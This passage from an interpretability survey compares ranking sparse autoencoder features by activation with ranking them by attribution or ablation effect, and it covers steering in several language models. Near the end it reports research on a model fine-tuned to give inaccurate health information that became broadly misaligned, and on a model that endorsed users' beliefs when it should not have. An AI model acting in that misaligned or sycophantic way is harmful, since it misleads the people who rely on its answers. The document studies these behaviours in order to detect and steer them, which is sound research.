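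Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the size of the error. Its leading term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, such as the logit difference. This term measures curvature, which is how much the gradient changes along the edit δ. They found that most of the curvature comes from the network after the edited component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. So you can't tell whether a component's attribution is reliable by inspecting the component alone. Their reliability score divides the size of the leading error term by the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate and may reverse its sign.

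Attribution's errors may be concentrated in a few places. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. This favours estimating every effect with attribution and measuring only a few exactly. Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to choose which features to ablate. *AtP* proposes testing random groups of components with low estimates to look for influential ones that attribution has missed.

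### Two ways to repair it

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with an average along the path from the baseline to the actual activation:

fᵢ × (average sensitivity as the activation goes from 0 to fᵢ)

On the curve above, the exact average gives the true effect, 0.993. In practice, the average comes from a limited number of points. With ten equal steps, taking the gradient at the far end of each step gives 0.77, and taking it at the middle gives 0.98. Marks and colleagues used ten steps and found the estimates significantly more accurate in the early layers, where the simple version fell short. Each step requires a backward pass. Zhang and Wang estimate that the method takes roughly 25 GPU-days per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters.

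Relevance propagation changes how the backward pass handles the network's nonlinear parts. Arora and colleagues use a version called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. For example, SiLU, a function found in many language models, multiplies its input z by a gate, σ(z), the sigmoid of z. At z = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient and the attribution are both zero. RelP treats the gate as a constant, fixed at its current value of 0.22. The attribution is then −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the amount that setting z to zero would remove from the output.

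RelP treats attention weights as constants too, along with the scaling factor in the normalisation layers. It also halves the gradient where two signals are multiplied, so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. Because it holds attention weights constant, RelP misses any effect a feature has by changing which tokens the model attends to.

Arora and colleagues compared the methods by how few units each needed to account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. RelP did better than ten-step integrated gradients in almost all settings. One exception was SAEs trained on the residual stream, the kind Templeton and colleagues used. For those, RelP takes less compute than integrated gradients, but this test is no evidence that it is more accurate.

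### What did contribute and what could have

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution, which is used to find features that did contribute to an output, from the gradient alone, which is used to find features that could contribute, whether or not they are active. To have contributed, a feature must be both active and able to affect the output.

Suppose the SAE also has a "lottery winnings" feature, which has a sensitivity of 3.0 but is inactive on the spam email. Its attribution is therefore zero, yet it ranks first by sensitivity, ahead of all three active features. It doesn't help explain why the model classified this email as spam, but someone who wanted to make the model output "spam" might try it first. However, ranking by sensitivity brings back the problem of units, because a longer decoder direction gives a larger sensitivity.

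Steering means forcing a feature's activation up or down to see what happens. The gradient predicts only the effect of a small change, and steering often makes a large one. Templeton and colleagues typically had to set features to values outside the range they had observed to see interesting effects, and at extreme values the model produced nonsense. If forcing "lottery winnings" up to 20 makes the model call every email spam, that shows what the feature can do at 20, but the feature played no part in the verdict on this email because its activation was zero.

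The methods can still be used together. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to select features that were likely to have caused unwanted behaviour, then tested those features separately by steering with them. They also suggest calculating attribution on text the model generated. If a person wrote the answer, attribution can still estimate which features made it more likely, but it can't explain a choice by the model, because the model never gave that answer.

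### Effects depend on the alternative

Choosing an alternative answer is part of the question being asked. A language model turns its logits into probabilities in a way that depends only on the differences between them, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. A feature that raises the score for "spam" by 2 may therefore make "spam" more likely, less likely or neither, depending on what it does to the other scores. For any two answers A and B with logits z_A and z_B:

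log P(A) − log P(B) = z_A − z_B

The logit difference thus measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other, and anything that raises both equally cancels out.

Suppose the email classifier had a third category, "charity appeal". Removing "requests for money" lowers the score for "spam" by 1.5, for "not spam" by 0.3 and for "charity appeal" by 2.0. The feature's effect is 1.2 when the alternative is "not spam", because it raises the score for "spam" more than the score for "not spam". The effect is −0.5 when the alternative is "charity appeal", because it raises that category's score more than the score for "spam".

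Templeton and colleagues found that the choice of alternative can change which features have large effects. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured each feature's effect on "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". With some other alternatives, the features with large effects included ones broadly related to trivia questions or geography. They suspect that these features were guiding the model to name a city rather than continue the sentence some other way. Comparing two cities largely excludes that part of the decision from the measurement.

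For longer answers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing generate two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour of interest and one without, and subtract the attributions. A feature that contributes equally to both completions scores zero, even if the model would have produced neither completion without it.

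## Are the most active features the ones that matter most for the answer?

In the spam example, ranking by effect reversed the activation ranking, but the example's numbers are invented. In real models, the two rankings partly agree. The most active features tend to matter more than weakly active or random ones, but often much less than features chosen by attribution.

### Two prompts and Claude 3 Sonnet

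The first clear test was the Kobe Bryant prompt that Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Reaching the answer "Sacramento" takes several steps, because Bryant played in Los Angeles, which is in California, whose capital is Sacramento. They used an SAE with about a million features at the model's middle layer, ablated each active feature, and ranked the features by their effect on "Sacramento" relative to "Albany".

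The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. These closely resemble the steps of the inference. But in a ranking by activation across the prompt, the Lakers feature was 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature, which responds to the city's telephone area codes, 162nd. Someone reading only the top 20 would have missed all three. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions.

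Three out of ten is still much better than chance. At least 162 features were active on the prompt, so ten picked at random would share at most 0.6 features, on average, with the ten that mattered most. The activation ranking gives some indication of which features affect the answer, but not enough for a reader to treat the top-ranked features as the reasons for it.

The features that matter depend on the question, as a related prompt shows. When the answer was the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the Boston Celtics), the Bryant and Lakers features had the largest effects on "Boston", followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected, since the answer doesn't depend on which state the team plays in.

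The two rankings agreed better on a simpler prompt, in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete "John feels". Templeton and colleagues sorted features by their effect on the model's preference for "sad" over "happy", using both ablation and attribution. Both methods put a feature for wanting to be alone first and one for sadness second. Sorting by average activation ranked several features highly because they respond strongly to the token marking the start of the text. Without those, the feature for wanting to be alone again came first, followed by a feature for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and a feature for the word "alone". Sorting by activation therefore placed two features for the prompt's wording above the sadness feature, which represents what the model seems to have inferred about John.

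Averaging over tokens may explain part of this difference. The sadness feature is active on "John feels", at the end of the prompt, so even a strong activation there adds little to an average over the whole text. Sorting by activation on the last token might have ranked sadness much higher. The study doesn't compare ways of combining tokens, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from using activation and how much from averaging.

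Across these case studies, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8. But Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mostly related to the output or to low-level details of the input, and revealed no interesting intermediate steps. The researchers suspect that the relevant computation in those cases happens before or after the middle layer. So the Bryant prompt may be unusual in how much an effect ranking reveals. The study gives overlap counts only for that prompt, so we can't tell whether the two rankings disagree as much on others.

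Their search for features suggests that the disagreement isn't rare. The most active features on a prompt were often about syntax, punctuation or specific words instead of the concept they were looking for, so they looked for features that were active on several prompts about that concept and inactive on contrasting ones. Sometimes ranking by activation was enough. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", the names of other bridges, and famous landmarks. These features describe well what the word refers to, but the ranking doesn't show which of them affect the next word.

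### Removing the most active features

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested the two rankings with Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For one ranking, they ordered the features at the ninth layer by average activation over the input. For the other, which they call GradSAE, they ordered them by average attribution and included only features that supported the answer. They then set the top features in each ranking to zero at every token and checked whether the model still gave exactly the right answer.

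| Number of features removed | Accuracy without the most active features | Accuracy without the features with the highest attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Removing the single feature with the highest attribution did more damage than removing the 20 most active features. Removing ten of the most active features still caused a drop of about 8 percentage points, while removing the ten least active caused a drop of only 1.5. Very weak features on the list therefore rarely mattered to the answer, which fits the view that small activations have small effects.

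The test favours attribution in two ways. First, the attributions came from the same answers whose loss the experiment measured, whereas average activation uses no information about the answer. Second, the activation ranking can mix features that support the correct answer with features that count against it, so removing a set of ten may change little because their effects partly cancel. Neither point makes the activation ranking a better explanation, because activations alone don't show a reader which features affect the answer or whether they support it.

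Reconstruction error is less of a worry here because the rebuilt state seems to have been good enough for these questions. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the team removed only the least active feature. The error could have lowered accuracy for both rankings, since the later layers, as the paper describes the method, receive the rebuilt state without the error added back. The team also repeated the experiment on an SAE for Llama 3 and reports that the results carry over.

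Guo and colleagues compared attribution with rankings based on how a feature's activation varies with the model's output across many prompts. They tested four models on tasks such as country capitals, antonyms and arithmetic, using each method to choose up to ten features per task. For every model and task, removing the features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect on new prompts than removing those chosen by correlation, rank tests or the coefficients of a linear predictor. A more elaborate statistical score did better than attribution on Gemma 2 2B but worse on the other three models.

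None of these scores is the same as activation strength on a single input, so the evidence about activation rankings is indirect. It still suggests that relying on size is not the only problem, because even a ranking that takes the model's answers into account can miss influential features if it is based only on observing the model, without estimating the effect of changing a feature. In the "Turkish" example, the elaborate score put the feature that barely affected the answer in first place and the more influential one in 23rd out of 39.

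### Steady activity and sudden changes

A feature that is on throughout a task may matter less than one that switches on at the decisive moment. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested this on models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They ranked features in three ways:

- by average activation over the whole task;
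- by average activation around key events, such as grasping or releasing an object;
- by how closely the activation around an event matched a spike or a step up or down, after subtracting the average level.

The experiment ablated the top features one at a time, keeping the reconstruction error in place, and counted how often the simulated robot still completed its task. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points. For the model π0.5, each range covers four layers.

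| Ranking | OpenVLA | π0.5, vision and language part | π0.5, action part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the task | −4.5 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Average around events | −4.2 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Change at events | −19.2 | −0.7 to −2.7 | −81.2 to −96.4 |
| Random active features | +0.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

On OpenVLA, which succeeded 68% of the time without ablation, features that changed at events mattered over four times as much as features with high average activation. The two lists shared just 5% of their top features. Restricting the average to the important moments hardly changed which features ranked highest, since the resulting list shared 95% of its top features with the list based on the overall average.

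The results for π0.5 don't separate the rankings so clearly. No single feature made much difference in its vision and language part. In its action part, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, and at one layer the features with high averages did more damage than those that changed at events. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the action part is broadly sensitive. When success rates are close to zero for every ranking, they can't distinguish between the rankings, but the comparison with random features shows that strongly active features in the action part matter a great deal.

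This experiment shows that average activation strength can be a poor guide to effect in one model and a good guide in another. All three rankings use activations rather than attribution, so we can't tell from it how much better a ranking by effect would have done.

### Why the rankings overlap at all

The activation and effect rankings overlap somewhat by definition, because attribution is a feature's activation times the answer's sensitivity to that feature. If the baseline is zero and the effect ranking uses absolute values, inactive features come last in both rankings.

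Including inactive features in a comparison can make a ranking look better than it is. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained separate classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2 Small's SAE activations and calculated how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' predictions. They then compared these scores with how much ablating each feature changed GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". For one classifier, the average rank correlation was 0.41 when the comparison included inactive features and 0.20 when it didn't. For the other, it fell from 0.35 to 0.08. So at least half of the apparent agreement came from telling active features from inactive ones. The scores measured contributions to the classifiers' predictions rather than GPT-2's, which may be another reason they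 did poorly, and the study covers one model, one SAE layer and one task. Still, any test of an activation ranking would benefit from checking the correlation without inactive features, because readers of the ranking only see active ones.

Among active features, the overlap depends on how much the activations and the sensitivities vary. For a feature with activation f and sensitivity s:

log |attribution| = log f + log |s|

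Suppose that the two terms on the right are unrelated across features and have standard deviations σ_f and σ_s. The correlation between log activation and log |attribution| is then:

r = σ_f / √(σ_f² + σ_s²)

If the two terms vary equally, r is 0.71, even though activation carries no information about sensitivity. If the sensitivities vary three times as much as the activations on this scale, r is 0.32. The rankings would match perfectly only if every feature had the same sensitivity, apart from its sign. This calculation is simplified, but it shows that a moderate overlap isn't evidence that the later layers are more sensitive to strongly active features.

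In a vision model described in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), activation made a large difference to the attribution ranking. The feature ranked second by attribution was only 146th by sensitivity, but its average activation of about 239 made up for its fairly low sensitivity. The top feature by attribution had both a high average activation, 340, and the third-highest sensitivity.

The overlap shrinks if strongly active features tend to have low sensitivities. This is likely for start-of-text features and for the dense features that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. In the spam example, the activations vary by a factor of 8 and the sensitivities by a factor of 40 in the opposite direction, so sensitivity determines the order of the features' effects on the answer.

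Ranking features by activation can also give a different order from ranking them by their effect on the answer, because activation strength doesn't show whether a feature supports an answer or counts against it, or whether it favors that answer over a particular alternative. The most active feature may count against "Sacramento", or support "Albany" just as much.

When a ranking covers many inputs instead of one, there is a further source of disagreement. Guo and colleagues show that a feature's average attribution has two parts. For a single token position:

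average attribution = average activation × average sensitivity + covariance

The covariance is positive if the feature tends to be more active on the inputs where the output is more sensitive to it. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one email in ten and is inactive on the rest. The sensitivity is 0.3 on the email where the feature is active and −0.1 on the other nine. The feature can only have an effect where it is active, and there it adds 3.0 to the logit difference, or 0.3 per email on average. Multiplying the average activation (1.0) by the average sensitivity (−0.06) gives −0.06, which would make the feature appear to count slightly against "spam". The covariance is the difference between these two figures, 0.36.

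Guo and colleagues found that, for a substantial share of the features they selected, the covariance between activation and sensitivity was larger than the product of their averages. The covariance can be especially important for rarely active features. A dashboard that listed average activations over a thousand emails could therefore be misleading even if it also listed average sensitivities.

### Features that are rarely active

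How often a feature is active is different from how strongly it activates, but the two are easy to confuse because a feature's average activation depends on both. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) examines 20 SAEs of four designs and compares how often each feature was active with whether it counted as "causal", meaning that its attribution was in the top 2%.

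In three of the designs, the rank correlations were between −0.70 and −0.10, so features that were active less often were more likely to count as causal. In TopK SAEs, the correlation was +0.74. Sarkar and Deka had predicted an overall correlation above 0.70, but found 0.24. They think the TopK result comes from the design, because keeping only the k largest values ties how often a feature is active to its average strength, and attribution depends on strength. The negative correlations count against any ranking that rewards a feature for being active on many tokens, such as the default order in Neuronpedia's newer search tool. They don't show that strong activations matter less, since a rare feature may be very strong when it appears.

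Their other main result is that larger dictionaries have a smaller share of influential features. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, keeping the average number of active features per token fixed. Across this range, the number of features active above a minimal rate grew 15.6 times, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number with attributions above a fixed threshold grew only 4.35 times, from 328 to 1,427. The influential share therefore fell from about 2% to 0.6%. This may mean that lists from larger SAEs contain more features with little effect on the output.

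But that conclusion depends on the threshold. In one check with a threshold ten times lower, the number of influential features grew about 21-fold, faster than the number of active ones. A larger SAE may also split one feature into several narrower ones whose individual attributions are too small to count, even if together they matter as much as the original feature did. And the scores are averages over 200 general texts, so a feature that is decisive on one unusual text could easily miss the cutoff.

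The word "causal" also somewhat overstates what this study measured. Its attributions had a correlation of 0.84 with the effects of replacing activations with values from another input, but only 0.36 with the effects of setting them to zero. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 for setting features to zero, on a few prompts they had chosen as examples.

### Influential features that never reach the list

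A feature that matters for the answer may be missing from the ranking because the SAE left it out. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Features that Make a Difference*, argue that ordinary training ignores downstream effects and so leads SAEs to neglect features that have small activations but a strong influence on the output. Their gradient SAE modifies the TopK rule to also use gradients when choosing which k features to keep. Its reconstructions preserved the original model's performance better than those of ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features.

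In the spam example with k = 2, an ordinary TopK rule keeps the greeting (activation 8.0) and the request for money (3.0), and sets the known sender (1.0) to zero. A rule that kept the two features with the largest attributions in absolute size would keep the known sender (attribution −2.0) and the request for money (1.2). Sorting by effect after an ordinary TopK step can't recover the known sender, because its activation is already zero.

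This is consistent with the finding that removing the least active features did almost no harm on SQuAD, because that experiment could only remove features that the SAE had learned and kept. Whatever the SAE had neglected was in the reconstruction error or mixed into other features, so removing features from the list can't reveal its effect.

Bal found a related problem, called causal inertness. In the toy model with 32 known features, Bal took the 22 that the model represented well and matched each to the SAE feature with the closest direction. Bal called the matching SAE feature inert if it was never active when the known feature was present. Setting it to zero would change nothing because it was already zero. The term therefore does not refer to a strongly active feature that has no effect.

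In the first experiment, 17 of the 22 matches were inert in a deliberately poor SAE, and 2 of 22 were inert in a good one. The 17 is inflated because only about a tenth of the known features had a close match in the poor SAE. In a second run that counted only close matches, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2, where 1 of 7 close matches was inert.

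The two inert matches in the good SAE arose because the toy model represented pairs of features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single feature for each line. Since activations can't be negative, that feature was active for one member of the pair and inactive for the other. A concept can therefore be present in the model's state, and have a direction that matches an SAE feature almost perfectly, without appearing in the list of active features.

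Bal's toy model has to reproduce its own input, so every feature it represents matters to some part of the output. When Bal ablated the matched features in the good SAE, the intended output changed by a median of 134 times the average change in the other outputs. These results are therefore no evidence that strongly active features often do nothing. A language model choosing between two words, however, can represent a great deal about a text that has no bearing on the choice.

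### How few cases the comparisons cover

There is little direct evidence for single prompts. Templeton and colleagues describe both rankings for two prompts, at one layer of one model, and count the overlap for one of them. The SQuAD experiment covers many more inputs but reports only average accuracy after removing features, which can't show how often the two rankings agree on individual questions. The robot study compares different summaries of activation, Sarkar and Deka study frequency, and Bal's main results come from a toy model. None of these studies compares the two rankings for a decision like the spam verdict, where a classifier assigns a whole document to a category.

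Ablation is also an imperfect measure of importance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the features with the largest ablation effects often depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. Across seeds, only 5.5% of the top 50 features were shared in GPT-2, compared with 87% in Gemma 2 2B. A feature can also have a real effect without being needed for the answer. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a study of how GPT-2 predicts names, removing one feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when that feature's name was the right answer, but the model was still correct on 98% of prompts after fifteen features were removed.

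Existing methods would be enough for better comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* ablates features chosen for a task and, as a control, random sets of the same size with similar activation strength and frequency. Removing the chosen features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. A similar control for activation rankings could compare equally active features with high and low attributions, over many prompts and at several layers. Repeating the comparison with each feature's maximum, mean and last-token activation would show how much of the disagreement on the "John feels" prompt came from averaging.

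## Does strong activation show which features can change the model's behaviour?

Forcing up a feature that is strongly active on texts about a topic often fails to make the model write about that topic. Many features mainly detect something in the input, and forcing them up does nothing useful to the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output usually works better for steering the model. But even successful steering is weak evidence about why the model gave its original answer.

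### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it writes. They score each feature for both roles. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction would promote most if the model converted it into logits without running the remaining layers.

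Arad and colleagues compute the input score by taking 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, finding the token with the highest activation in each, and calculating what share of those tokens are on this list.

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and force the feature up by ten times the activation of the prompt's strongest feature. They then look at whichever listed token ranks highest among the model's predictions:

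output score = P(after steering) − P(before steering), where P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A token with a substantial probability ranks near the top, so the bracketed term is close to 1 and the score is roughly how much steering raises the token's probability.

One feature at layer 8 is strongly active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues greatly amplified it, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 whose direction promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent description of a girl with messy hair.

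They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those few tended to promote words that commonly appear next to the expected ones. For example, steering with a "contact" feature produced "lenses".

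Neither score depends on how strongly a feature is active on a particular prompt, so this isn't a direct test of an activation ranking. But it suggests that most features in a ranking from an early layer are detectors, however the list is sorted. If "requests for money" is an input feature, its activation may be good evidence that the email asks for money, but artificially increasing that activation may not make a model ask for money.

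A direction can detect something perfectly and still be nearly useless for steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) finds a direction that separates made-up entities from real ones without error from layer 5 onwards. Pushing the model along it barely changes behaviour, and if anything makes fabrication worse. Pushing along a different direction makes the model refuse to answer, but that direction detects made-up entities only weakly. This gap between detection and control appears in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. These are directions in the model's state rather than SAE features, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs.

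### Selecting features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score helps to choose features for steering. They steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how many of its 20 listed tokens appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The average for all late-layer features was only about 0.8, so being in a late layer does not alone explain the higher average for high-scoring features.

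This test is somewhat circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and success. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. A language model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the intended concept, following the instructions and reading fluently, and the final score is their harmonic mean. On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the final score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, which are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered features with the benchmark's published SAE scores, 0.191 and 0.140, instead of their own unfiltered run. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

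Someone who wants to steer a model might instead look for an SAE whose features are easy to describe. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe features and predict which new texts would activate them. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

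The two measures had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, which is the share of SAE pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there were no ties, they agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54 with about 50 active features per token) and absent or slightly negative for the densest. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the easiest features to describe within one SAE are better for steering.

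To choose individual features, Wang and colleagues measure how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence about the next token. They define token confidence from the k most likely tokens:

Cₖ = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

and rank features by the size of the change in Cₖ. Suppose k = 2 and the two most likely tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, so C₂ is 0.95. If amplifying a feature changes the two highest probabilities to 0.98 and 0.01, C₂ rises to 2.31, a change of 1.36. Wang and colleagues interpret a higher value as lower confidence, although in this example the prediction has become more confident. The ranking isn't affected, because it ignores the sign. Unlike the output score, this criterion doesn't check which words become more likely, so a feature could rank highly by changing the output in an unhelpful way.

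The criterion nevertheless gave the best steering scores on all three models:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that the new criterion improves on the output score by an average of 52.52%, but the scores in the table give smaller gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.52% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the average gain over no selection is about 128% for the new criterion and about 75% for the output score. They also divided the features into tiers and kept the tier that steered best for each SAE, which may make the method look better than it is.

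They then found almost no correlation (−0.069) between an SAE's interpretability and its improvement from selection, and concluded that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the best steering features. But this correlation uses each SAE's percentage gain, not the steering score of its selected features. More interpretable SAEs could start with higher scores, gain the same percentage as the others and still be ahead afterwards. The result shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection helps.

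Filtering features by output score doesn't always help. *From Input to Output* (2026) selected features using descriptions of both what activates them and what they do to the output. It compared steering scores on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B, varying how many features each filter kept. By this measure, the combined approach did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. Knowing what activates a feature, as well as what it does to the output, may therefore still be useful for choosing features.

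Guo and colleagues compared observation with sensitivity as guides to steering. In 28 comparisons across four models, they used a statistical score to pick candidate features, then steered with each one by an amount scaled to its highest observed activation. The most sensitive feature had the largest effect in 16 comparisons, the feature with the highest statistical score in 3, and the feature with the largest coefficient in a linear predictor in 1. When they steered five times as far, sensitivity was also a poor guide, because the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

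### What a feature's weights say about its output

Researchers can also look for output features without running any text through the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, convert each decoder direction into logits and check whether it clearly promotes one group of words. A feature passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, the model represents those tokens with similar vectors, and the feature's influence is concentrated on a few tokens. A feature that promotes "freezer", "frozen" and "cold" would be a good candidate.

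On average across layers, 24.01% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, so they don't show that about a quarter of features directly predict output tokens. Liu and Deng set each of the three thresholds at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, 12.5% of features would pass all three tests if the tests were independent, and 50% would if the tests always gave the same result. The pattern across layers changed little when they made the thresholds stricter or looser.

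In Gemma, the share is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The early peak probably includes many input features. Gemma uses the same vectors to represent incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, so a direction that matches an incoming token also appears to promote that token. This would explain why Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero in Gemma's early layers. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors for input and output, and its share starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer.

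Ablation supports the classification. Liu and Deng removed features that had passed, each on the text that activates it most, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the layers they tested, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features that were active on the same token and had vectors of matching length.

A feature that doesn't promote any words can still matter. Liu and Deng identified features that influence attention in the next layer, either by changing which tokens a given token attends to or by making it attract more attention from later tokens. In each test, removing features of the first type changed the targeted attention at least 43 times as much, at the median, as removing comparison features. For the second type, the factor was at least 9. The output score would probably miss many such features. In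 the spam example, one of them might direct the model's attention to the sender's address without promoting any word.

### Two lists from a misbehaving model

OpenAI's study of unwanted behaviour is a practical test of how to find features that can change a model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing began with a model that other training had made misbehave. Its developers had fine-tuned it to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned much more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one acceptable, and made two lists of features:

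- the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution between the misaligned and acceptable answers;
- the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved model.

The second list ranks features by how much their activation differs between two models, not by raw activation on one input, so a feature that is extremely active in both would not appear. This makes it more targeted than an ordinary activation ranking, but it still did worse than attribution.

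Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the lists by suppressing each feature in the misaligned model and increasing its activation in the well-behaved one, with GPT-5 grading the answers. The attribution list had more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and its features had a larger effect on average. The two researchers expected this because a feature's activation can change during fine-tuning without contributing to the behaviour.

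They repeated the experiment with a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, this time using 148 pairs of completions. The attribution list again contained more features that could steer the behaviour and had the larger average effect.

The same feature came first on the attribution list in both cases. It also had the strongest effect of any feature on either list when forced up, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described it as long political argumentation about policy, ideology and emotionally charged public debate, based on the texts that activate it most. GPT-5 
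described it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary based on the text the model wrote when steered with it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature, after its effect. A reader of a feature list who had only the first description would probably have taken the feature as a sign that the model was thinking about politics.

The comparison supports attribution over activation differences for finding features to steer with, but it doesn't show how well raw activation on a single prompt would have worked. A feature could also appear on the attribution list with an SAE activation of zero, because the calculation ignores the encoder and uses how far the model's state extends along the decoder direction, compared with its average.

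### The same feature in different contexts

A feature that changes the output as intended on one prompt may change it differently on another. Removing the feature always moves the rebuilt state in the same direction, but later layers can turn that change into different effects depending on the rest of the text.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, from July 2026, measures a feature's effect by removing it in up to 64 contexts and recording how every logit changes. It then tests whether the changes point in one consistent direction by averaging their similarity across all pairs of contexts. If they don't, it checks for looser patterns, such as two opposite directions or a small set of directions.

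The study separates features tied to fixed information from features involved in an operation. The first kind were selected with a task about which country a city is in, and the second mostly with tasks such as copying earlier words or applying made-up rules. Very few features of either kind had effects in a single consistent direction. Among the country features with enough contexts to analyse, 5 of 7,715 did in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third. Another 14% to 36% had effects that varied within some simpler pattern. For the operations, counting a feature more than once if several tasks share it, 3 of 239 cases had a consistent direction and 159 fitted none of the patterns.

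A feature that helps with copying may do the same job every time and still be a poor choice for steering, because increasing its activation has no fixed result. If the word to copy is "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, the feature has to raise different logits.

The test is strict, though, because it measures changes across the whole vocabulary. Suppose that removing "requests for money" lowers the logit for "spam" by 1.2 on two emails and leaves "not spam" unchanged. It also raises "urgent" by 2 on the first email and "sale" by 2 on the second. The similarity between the two changes is only 0.26, where 1 means the same direction, but the effect on the choice between "spam" and "not spam" is identical. A feature without a consistent overall effect could still have a consistent effect on a particular decision. The study also covers only one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

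### A feature that can change an answer may not have caused it

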